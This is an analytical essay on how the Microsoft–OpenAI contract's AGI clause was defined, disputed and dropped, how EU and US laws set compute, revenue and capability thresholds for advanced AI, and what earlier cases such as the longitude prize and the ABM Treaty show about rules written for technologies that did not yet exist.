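From 2019 until 27 April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies reportedly changed what counted as AGI, then changed who decided, and finally stopped using the term. Their contracts are private, so outsiders know the clause only from company announcements, court filings and press reports.

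### A charter definition with the board as judge

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's charter already defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The contract may have used the same definition, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

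The clause was apparently meant to keep the most powerful AI out of one company's commercial control. The charter's definition suits that purpose fairly well, because a system that could do most paid work would give its owner enormous power. But the definition is vague enough that two judges could easily disagree about whether a system meets it.

According to Elon Musk, who later sued both companies, the contract left it to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit alone to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A board with different members might have decided differently on the same evidence. In November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, and most of its members left within days as he returned.

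Declaring a new technology AGI would have excluded it from Microsoft's licence, so OpenAI seemed to have a reason to declare AGI early. Musk argued that the new board had "every reason to delay", because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers and had received only a fraction of the $10 billion. Both incentives were plausible, but the reason to delay would have weakened as OpenAI found other sources of money and computing power. If Microsoft had contested a declaration, the outcome might have depended both on what the model could do and on whether Microsoft could challenge the board's judgement at all.

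### The reported $100 billion profit test

In December 2024, The Information reported on an agreement the companies had made in 2023. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This test has poor content validity. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that only designs weight-loss drugs. A system that could do every job might never earn that much if competitors with similar systems forced prices down to cost. The result would also depend on the price of chips, which is unrelated to intelligence.

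The profit test looks much more reliable if it counts only profits already earned, since auditors can usually agree on those. But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which may include future ones. Someone would then have to forecast them, and two accountants with the same books could disagree by tens of billions of dollars. They would also need to know how many years of profit to count. The word "only" could also mean that the profit test was necessary but not sufficient, and that OpenAI had to meet some further condition.

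OpenAI would have wanted an optimistic forecast, because passing the test would have limited Microsoft's rights. To dispute the forecast, Microsoft would have had to argue that OpenAI, which it partly owned, was worth less than OpenAI's managers claimed.

The test makes sense as a commercial term, since Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay its early investors the full return they had been promised. Calling this condition "full repayment" instead of "AGI" would change its meaning very little, which suggests that the test had little to do with general intelligence.

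### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In *Complaint* (2024), Musk asked a San Francisco court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that he knew of from news reports.

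His evidence included GPT-4's exam results. The model scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning, and got 77% on an exam for sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

Exams are a small and unusual sample of paid work. Musk concluded from GPT-4's exam results that it was better than humans at "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, but OpenAI's charter requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most" such work. The Decoder added that GPT-4 reasoned poorly on other benchmarks, such as GAIA.

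Elsewhere in the complaint, Musk described the basic concept of AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 arguably met that description but not the charter's definition, which accounts for part of the disagreement. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) introduced a third wording, describing AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans" and leaving out both autonomy and economic value.

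Musk's request had two further difficulties. He said himself that the licence left the decision to OpenAI's board, yet he was asking a court to make it. He argued that the new board lacked the expertise and independence to decide. Also, if The Information's report is right, the companies had agreed on the profit test before he sued, so GPT-4 would have needed the ability to earn about $100 billion to count as AGI, regardless of its exam results.

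Musk dropped this suit the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). In August 2024 he filed another in federal court. In the count reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he adds two newer models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to the models at issue and says the defendants deny that any of them is AGI. OpenAI therefore had to argue in court that its best models had not reached AGI, its own goal.

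The case moved away from that question. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California offered to hear the core claims quickly and put the rest of the 26 on hold. Two months later she dismissed Musk's claim that his emails with the defendants formed an express contract, but let him argue that their conduct implied one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). Musk's AI expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, offered four opinions about the power of AI, its risks and the incentives to build it, but none about whether a particular model was AGI. The judge admitted three of the four in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

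The jury considered two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors found Musk had brought both too late, so they did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Nor did they rule on the merits of his complaint about OpenAI's change of structure (Fortune, 2026). The judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict of 18 May 2026. No court appears to have decided whether GPT-4 was AGI.

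### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies had meanwhile changed the procedure themselves. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* mentions earlier warnings that the old clause left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's decisions. Microsoft had the leverage to change the clause because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a for-profit business. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not restructured by the end of the year.

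The announcement did not define AGI or say who would choose the panel. *Computing* reports that the two companies would set it up together, but their joint statement does not mention this. Without a published definition, outsiders could not judge whether the panel would consider the right abilities, and they had little reason to expect that two panels would agree.

The panel could protect Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI too early. But it had no announced power to act if OpenAI declared AGI too late or never, so it did not address Musk's worry about delay.

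Microsoft would also lose less from a finding of AGI under the October terms. The earlier clause gave it no rights to AGI, but the October terms let it keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products even after AGI. The table compares the October terms with those that replaced them six months later.

| What Microsoft had | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
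| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended, though OpenAI's products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The revenue share alone gave both companies a strong interest in the panel's decision. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $10 billion for each additional year before the panel verified AGI.

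The wording left room for other disputes. Microsoft could now develop AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology, its models were subject to limits on computing power "prior to AGI being declared". The revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI and the panel rejected the declaration, Microsoft would still be owed its revenue share, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether the computing limits would still apply.

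### Dates in place of AGI

On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms, under which the revenue share continues through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Their announcement does not mention AGI or a panel. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, which supports Willison's reading. Articles that still describe the panel as in force are out of date.

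A date is about as reliable as a trigger can be, but it has no content validity as a measure of AGI, since 2030 will arrive whatever OpenAI builds. The new terms help Microsoft if progress is fast and OpenAI if it is slow. If a panel would have verified AGI in 2028, OpenAI has to keep paying for two more years unless it reaches the cap. If verification would have taken until 2040, OpenAI's payments stop ten years sooner. The two sides could still have an ordinary accounting dispute over which revenue counts.

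### What the earlier versions would have said about Astra

Brockman declared an "AGI era" when OpenAI released Astra, just over four months after the clause ended. Nobody had to apply the clause's terms to Astra, so the verdicts below are conjecture.

The board could have defended either answer under the charter definition. To answer yes, it would have had to read "economically valuable work" as mainly computer work and excuse Astra's weaker results on office automation. Brockman's view would not have decided the question, because a majority of the board would have had to agree.

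Astra would almost certainly have failed the profit test if only past profits counted. At Musk's trial, a Microsoft executive put the company's total revenue from its relationship with OpenAI at about $9.5 billion, less than the $13 billion it had invested. That figure is revenue rather than profit, and the test's $100 billion threshold was the total for all the early investors, but the gap is very large. If future profits counted, OpenAI could have argued that Astra passed, and the outcome would have depended on whose forecast the companies accepted.

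OpenAI did not officially claim that Astra was AGI, so the expert panel would have had nothing to verify. If OpenAI had claimed it, the choice of panelists could have decided the result, because outside experts disagreed about Astra.

Brockman might also have spoken differently if the clause had still been in force. Microsoft could have read his comment as a first step towards ending its revenue share, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted to approve the comment. By September, he could call Astra AGI without affecting what either company owed. This removes one reason to suspect his motives, although OpenAI still benefits from the publicity.

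### Why the companies removed the clause

One explanation is that the definition was unworkable. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* criticizes the definition as vague and compares it to a judge's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". The article also illustrates the problem by accident. It describes systems that outperform "most humans" at valuable work, whereas the charter says "humans at most economically valuable work", and a system could meet one of these definitions but not the other.

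The other explanation is that the companies' commercial interests changed. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal, and that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action. The April terms then allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud provider. This left the clause with less effect, because the exclusivity that AGI would have ended was already gone.

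The commercial explanation accounts for the timing better. The definition was no vaguer in April than in February, when the companies said they were keeping it, and there is no sign that either side had tried to use it between those months. If vagueness had been the only problem, they could have replaced "until AGI" with a date and left the other terms unchanged. But they also ended Microsoft's exclusivity, capped OpenAI's payments and stopped Microsoft's payments to OpenAI.

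But a wish to sell through other clouds does not explain why the companies detached the revenue share from technical progress, because they could have ended exclusivity and still let the payments stop when a panel verified AGI. OpenAI said that the new agreement offered "long-term clarity" and greater predictability, which fits the view that an undefined trigger had become a nuisance. Neither company has explained this change directly. The most likely explanation is that the cloud deal led them to renegotiate, and that neither wanted to leave billions of dollars dependent on a panel's idea of AGI.

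## Thresholds for advanced AI in law

Most legislators, like OpenAI and Microsoft in their latest contract, have avoided making legal duties depend on AGI. The European Union and three US states base duties mainly on how much computation went into training a model. They also have rules that depend on what a model can do, though developers often assess their own models. A few US federal texts do name AGI or superintelligence, including a proposed ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

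### Computation as a stand-in for capability

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The act presumes that it does if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

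*C ≈ 6ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European line.

The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Because this compares models with each other rather than with people, a model could qualify while being far below human level, if nothing better existed. It could also stop qualifying when better models came out, although it would be no less able to cause harm. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't change when better models come out, so a 2024 model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train is still above it. The compute threshold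 and the description of capabilities it stands in for can therefore classify the same model differently.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Guidelines from July 2025 add that this argument should be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

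The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the amount of computation. The threshold therefore mostly determines who has to make the case, the developer for a model above it or the Commission for one below it.

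### Three American states and a revenue test

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The forecasting question that Metaculus annulled used the same number. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

All three laws reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is a reasonable measure of which developers can afford to comply, but a weak indicator of how capable their models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train the most powerful model in the world without counting as large. In New York, it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents,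 but would not need a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version of the law covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. As computing got cheaper, the cost threshold would have excluded larger and larger training runs. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then costs about $139 million. If the price fell by a third, the same run would cost about $93 million, and the law would no longer cover it.

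New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the act's definition of a covered model now follows California's. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its threshold counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can't stay under it by stopping the first run early and doing the rest of the training under another name.

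### How well computation tracks ability

Some evidence supports using computation as a proxy. When developers use similar methods, errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as models get larger and train on more text. Ilić and Gignac's results for larger models also support it. This evidence supports comparisons between similar models from about the same time, but a law has to cover models built in different ways over many years.

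GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a few months earlier, but probably took less computation to train. OpenAI hasn't published the training computation for either model, so outsiders can only estimate it. Computation is therefore a much less reliable measure for them than for someone who can inspect the developer's records.

Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student" that can do many of the same things. The student's own training may need a small fraction of the teacher's computation. New York's original law covered students that cost more than $5 million to train, but the amended text has no such clause.

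None of these thresholds includes the computation a model uses when it runs. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended partly on how long it reasoned, even though its training computation was the same each time. A developer that can choose between more training and longer reasoning could shift computation from training to reasoning, where the law doesn't count it.

Better training methods also make any fixed line go out of date, but it is less obvious which way the line should move. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, while the leading developers use four times as much computation every year. Starting from 10²⁶, a line that follows a fixed ability after *t* years is at

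*10²⁶ / 2ᵗ*

and a line that follows the leading developers is at

*10²⁶ × 4ᵗ*

After two years, these lines would be at 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁷, a factor of 64 apart. A legislator worried about models helping people make biological weapons should want the lower line, because the weapons are no less dangerous when better models exist, while someone who wants to watch only the most advanced systems should want the higher one. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds to reflect "the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason. This requirement and the definition in the preamble favour the higher line, although the lower one seems closer to the purpose of preventing harm.

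### Tests of what a model can do

The state laws also have capability thresholds, but the legislators left the developers to write them. New York requires large developers to publish a framework for "defining and assessing thresholds" at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

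- "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

"Expert-level" raises the same difficulty as "human-level", even though the numbers make the threshold look precise. A model could help as much as a doctoral student but less than someone who has worked on weapons for twenty years, and the law doesn't specify which of them counts as the expert.

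A company's own label for a model can have legal effects in New York. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own rules. If OpenAI's published framework promises certain safeguards for a Critical model in 2027 and the company doesn't provide them, the state could sue.

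This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise little, because a company that sets a strict threshold risks a penalty when its model crosses it, while a company with a lax one may never have to act. Developers can also change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties don't stop them from weakening a framework, though the risk of public embarrassment may limit how far they go.

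The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. An auditor should therefore catch a developer that ignores its own threshold, but could still approve one that sets a bad threshold and follows it.

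Public officials judge a model's capabilities in only a few cases. The European Commission does so when it designates a model, and the director of the US National Security Agency does so in a classified process that developers enter voluntarily.

### Federal texts that name AGI or superintelligence

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines several terms, including "innovation ecosystem", but does not define AGI.

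Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal define superintelligence in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also define it in a summary of their planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Text | What counts | What depends on it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
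| Section 1535 | AGI, undefined | A committee's work and a report due by 31 January 2027 | Law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match people "across most domains or tasks" *and* potentially modify itself in ways that could escape control | Studies and advice for Congress | No action since its referral to a committee, as of June 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar summary | AI that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" *or* disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison | Announced on 3 September 2026 |

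Both definitions of superintelligence include systems that only match human cognitive performance. Morris and colleagues reserve the term for systems that outperform all humans, and would call a system that matched the median skilled adult a Competent AGI. A voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realise that a ban using either definition would also cover human-level AI.

The bill might even ban Astra. Astra matches or beats most people at mathematics, unfamiliar games and a good deal of computer work, which a prosecutor could call a broad range. Its developer would point to the office tasks it fails. The dispute would resemble the one over "most" in OpenAI's charter, but here someone could go to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Sanders and Casar may still make the wording clearer, since they had not released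 the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is harder to meet because it requires all three characteristics, though words like "potentially" and "plausibly" make it easy to allege that a system has the one about self-modification. Whether a system meets the definition also matters less, because a developer that trained a system with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a federal testing programme even if nobody considered the system superintelligent. A developer that deployed such a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

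The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that writes six sentences when asked for five would qualify. Whether this breadth matters depends on how the term is used. It does little harm in a programme that collects data about incidents, but it would be absurd in a trigger for a shutdown.

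The missing definition in section 1535 is also fairly harmless because the committee can choose its own. But its report to Congress could put AGI decades away if the committee takes AGI to mean full automation of labour, or say AGI has arrived if the committee requires only breadth. The committee may not have chosen a definition yet. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, three months after the deadline for creating it.

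### A capable model just below the line

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a teacher model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps it for internal use. It then distils the teacher into a student model using 9 × 10²⁴ operations and sells access to the student. When the student reasons for long enough, it finds software flaws as well as the most advanced models do, and it matches them at most other tasks.

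The student model is below every threshold in force. Under New York's law, the company has to manage the risks of the teacher model, even though nobody outside the company can use it. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the student or report an incident in which the student attacks a hospital. The same is true in Illinois, where developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

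New York's lawyers could reply that distillation is one of the "other material modifications" whose computation the law adds to that of the original training run. The teacher's 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then count towards the student. The company would answer that the student is a new model with its own parameters. The company's reading seems better, especially since the legislature dropped the clause on distillation. The original law would have covered the student, because training it would cost about $12.5 million at the chip prices assumed above, more than twice the $5 million limit.

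The EU's law applies to the student model more directly. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it falls into the regulated class if it has them. A company that knows its student has such capabilities must therefore notify the Commission. If the company doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model, provided it finds out about those capabilities.

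If a different company had trained the student on outputs it bought from the first, the state laws would not apply to that company, because it would never have trained a frontier model.

### How a legal threshold differs from a forecasting question

When Metaculus resolves a question wrongly, forecasters lose points, but a wrong legal classification can burden a harmless company or leave the public exposed to a dangerous model. These two legal errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose complying with a transparency law costs $2 million per model, and applying the law to a dangerous model prevents $1 billion of damage on average. The law then breaks even if one in 500 covered models is dangerous, so a compute threshold could be worth having even if it wrongly covers the other 499. The same error rate would be unacceptable for a ban enforced with prison sentences.

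A developer can design a model to stay below a legal threshold, whereas forecasters usually can't change whether an event happens. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ or distil a larger model into a smaller one. Some avoidance is harmless, or even what legislators want, if the developer ends up with a less capable model. The duties in the state laws are light compared with the cost of a large training run, so few companies would make a worse product to avoid them. Avoidance would be a bigger problem if the same threshold triggered a ban.

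Courts can limit avoidance by considering a law's purpose. European courts do this more readily than American ones, which tend to put more weight on the wording. But judges have much more freedom to interpret "material modifications" than a number, and could hardly apply a threshold of 10²⁵ to a value of 9 × 10²⁴. Unlike Metaculus, a court usually can't annul a case that was unforeseen when the rules were written.

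Legislators often want their definitions to change, although changing a definition partway through a forecasting question is unfair to forecasters, as when Metaculus relaxed its exam requirement. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and, from 2028, must report on it every year with any updates it recommends, but the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by law. Basumallik and colleagues warn that standards fixed in legislation can quickly become outdated and be hard to adjust.

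### Crude numbers or vague standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. A compute threshold is a rule, while "high impact capabilities" is a standard.

Crude rules such as compute thresholds have a practical advantage when the technology is new. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. Relying on a capability test can also be circular. One aim of these laws is to make developers test their models, but a law that covered only models known to be dangerous would need the test results first. A numerical threshold also helps small companies, which can see that they are far below it without paying a lawyer.

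Standards work better than fixed rules when something unexpected happens. Legislators who wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into law didn't have to foresee distillation to regulate it, but they did have to choose wording broad enough to include it. A vague standard also makes it riskier for a company to stay just below the line, because nobody knows exactly where it is. The drawback is that officials may treat similar models differently, and a cautious company may avoid doing something the law was never meant to prevent.

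The EU's combination of a numerical threshold and a standard seems better than either alone. The threshold settles most cases with little effort, and the standard can cover a model like the distilled student. This works only if the Commission has the staff and information to notice such a model, since a developer just below the threshold has little reason to draw attention to it. The American states could do this too, by letting a regulator designate individual models for the same reporting duties. For a ban, a designation based on published evidence, with a right of appeal, would be fairer than leaving each developer to guess what "a broad range" means.

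## Earlier rules written for technologies that did not yet exist

Long before anyone drafted a law on AI, governments wrote rules for other technologies that nobody had built. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize for a way to find longitude at sea, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences that neither could yet make. Physicists later named a milestone for quantum computers years before anyone could claim that a machine had reached it.

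### The longitude prize

A sailor in 1714 could work out latitude from the sun or stars but had no reliable way to find longitude. One idea was to carry a clock set to the time at a known port and compare it with local time. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, so a difference of four minutes means one degree of longitude. But no clock kept good enough time on a moving ship. Parliament acknowledged in the preamble to the Longitude Act (Royal Museums Greenwich, *Longitude Act 1*) that the known methods were "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice".

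The Act offered larger rewards for greater accuracy.

| Largest permitted error | Equivalent clock error | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 degree | 4 minutes | £10,000 |
| ⅔ of a degree | 2 minutes 40 seconds | £15,000 |
| ½ a degree | 2 minutes | £20,000 |

The top reward allowed an error of about three seconds a day on a six-week voyage. A method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea" (quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*). According to Gould's *The Marine Chronometer* (1923), the commissioners would pay half the reward when a majority of them thought a method practicable and useful, and the other half when a ship using it had sailed to the West Indies within the error limit.

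The clockmaker John Harrison finished his fourth marine timekeeper, H4, in 1759. Two years later his son William took it to Jamaica. After allowing for its *rate*, the steady amount a clock gains or loses each day, the Harrisons found it five seconds slow on arrival, a twenty-fourth of the permitted error.

The commissioners, by then known as the Board of Longitude, refused to certify the result. They objected that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude accurately enough to check the clock, and they distrusted the way the Harrisons had measured its rate. Both were reasonable complaints about the measurement. The magazine Ocean Navigator argues that we still don't know how well H4 performed on that voyage.

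Others suspected luck. Someone could take a gross of ordinary watches to the West Indies and claim the prize with whichever one happened to be right. Suppose each watch gains or loses at a constant rate of up to three minutes a day, with every rate in that range equally likely. After six weeks its error could be anything up to 126 minutes either way, so it has a 1 in 63 chance of being within two minutes. The chance that at least one of 144 watches succeeds is

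*1 − (62/63)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 90%*

This objection was weaker against Harrison, who had committed to a single watch before the ship sailed. Still, a second voyage was a sensible way to rule out luck. This time William Harrison declared in advance that H4 would gain one second a day, so he couldn't later choose a rate that made the watch look more accurate. When the ship reached Barbados in 1764, H4's error was 38.4 seconds, about a third of the limit. In February 1765 the Board agreed unanimously that H4 had met the strictest accuracy requirement.

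### Whether anyone else could make the watch

The Board still didn't pay. It wanted Harrison to explain how H4 worked before he received the first half of the reward, and to produce other timekeepers that performed equally well before he got the second. Its members doubted that one handmade watch with a secret mechanism was a practicable method for a whole fleet. Parliament put these demands into a new Act, and Harrison protested that they were "not thought of" in the old one.

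Harrison took H4 apart in front of a committee and received the first half of the reward in October 1765. The Board then gave the watch to Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, for a long trial. Maskelyne had promoted a rival method, which used the moon's position among the stars. He reported that H4 could not be relied on to keep longitude within a degree on a six-week voyage. Gould calls this verdict far too harsh, partly because the trial exposed the watch to temperatures well outside the range for which Harrison had adjusted it.

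King George III had Harrison's next watch tested at his own observatory, where it erred by 4.5 seconds in ten weeks. The Board refused to consider any trial except its own. Harrison petitioned Parliament, which granted him £8,750 in 1773. Whether he received the full £20,000 prize depends on which payments are counted. Gould includes earlier payments for Harrison's experiments and considers it paid, while the writer Dava Sobel says the prize itself was never paid in full.

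The doubt about copying was partly justified. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall built a duplicate of Harrison's watch, and Captain Cook praised it after using it in the South Seas. But Harrison had advised Kendall personally, and Gould thinks nobody could have built the watch from the drawings and notes the Board published.

The dispute about accuracy lasted from 1762 to 1765 and ended with a better test, while the dispute about practicability continued for another eight years, until Parliament intervened. *Law and Longitude* (Siegel, 2009) rejects the popular view that the Board cheated Harrison and argues that the Board's interpretation of the Act was reasonable. This is persuasive for the first half of the reward, since a method that only one man can supply may not be practicable, but less persuasive for the second half, because the original Act required a successful voyage and H4 had made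 one.

### A treaty clause about "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Two of its provisions, both printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, applied to future systems. Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Under Agreed Statement D, if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion". The two countries would hold this discussion in a joint commission, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit.

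A laser weapon in orbit could fall under both provisions. In 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defence research programme that included such weapons. In October 1985 his administration said the treaty allowed both countries to develop and test space-based defences that used new physical principles, though not to deploy them. Arms control experts had generally understood Article V to ban such tests.

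Both sides relied on the treaty's definition of a missile defence system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The administration read this list as limiting what Article V covered, and argued that the negotiators would not have needed Statement D if Article V already banned lasers in space. Its critics replied that "currently" made the list a description of 1972 technology. They said Statement D was needed because the treaty permitted a small number of fixed defences on land, where either side might otherwise have installed lasers. The critics' reading seems better because it gives both provisions a purpose.

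This dispute started because one government wanted to build something and needed to know whether the treaty allowed it. Nobody had a space-based laser to classify yet, so no test of the technology could have resolved the dispute. The Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

The treaty also left unclear how to distinguish defences against shorter-range missiles from the defences it restricted. Later agreements, which never took effect, set numerical thresholds, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The treaty would not limit a system with interceptors slower than 3 km per second, provided nobody tested it against targets faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km. But for systems with faster interceptors, which were the harder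 cases, each country would decide for itself whether its own systems complied.

### Google, IBM and quantum supremacy

The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" for the point at which a quantum computer does something an ordinary computer cannot, according to ITPro's *Google and IBM debate "quantum supremacy" in academic spat*. No quantum computer could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because an ordinary computer can solve the same problems given enough time. Most experts therefore take "cannot" to mean "cannot for all practical purposes", according to Nautilus' *Google and IBM Clash Over Milestone Quantum Computing Experiment*. Vice's *Why IBM Thinks Google Hasn’t Achieved Quantum Supremacy* gives a different standard, a task that would take an ordinary computer more than a human lifetime.

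In October 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore processor had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the best supercomputer about 10,000 years. In *On "quantum supremacy"*, IBM replied that a classical computer could do it in 2.5 days. The 10,000 years and the 2.5 days were both estimates, and both companies had an interest in the answer. IBM had built the supercomputer and had its own 53-qubit quantum processor, the same size as Google's.

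Sycamore was about 1.6 billion times faster than the supercomputer by Google's estimate, and about 1,080 times faster by IBM's. Under the lifetime standard, Sycamore meets the milestone by Google's estimate but not by IBM's, so the companies would still have had to work out whose estimate was right. If the definition had required a machine to be 1,000 times faster, Sycamore would have qualified by either estimate. A numerical threshold could therefore have avoided the dispute, but only if it had happened to fall outside the range between the two estimates.

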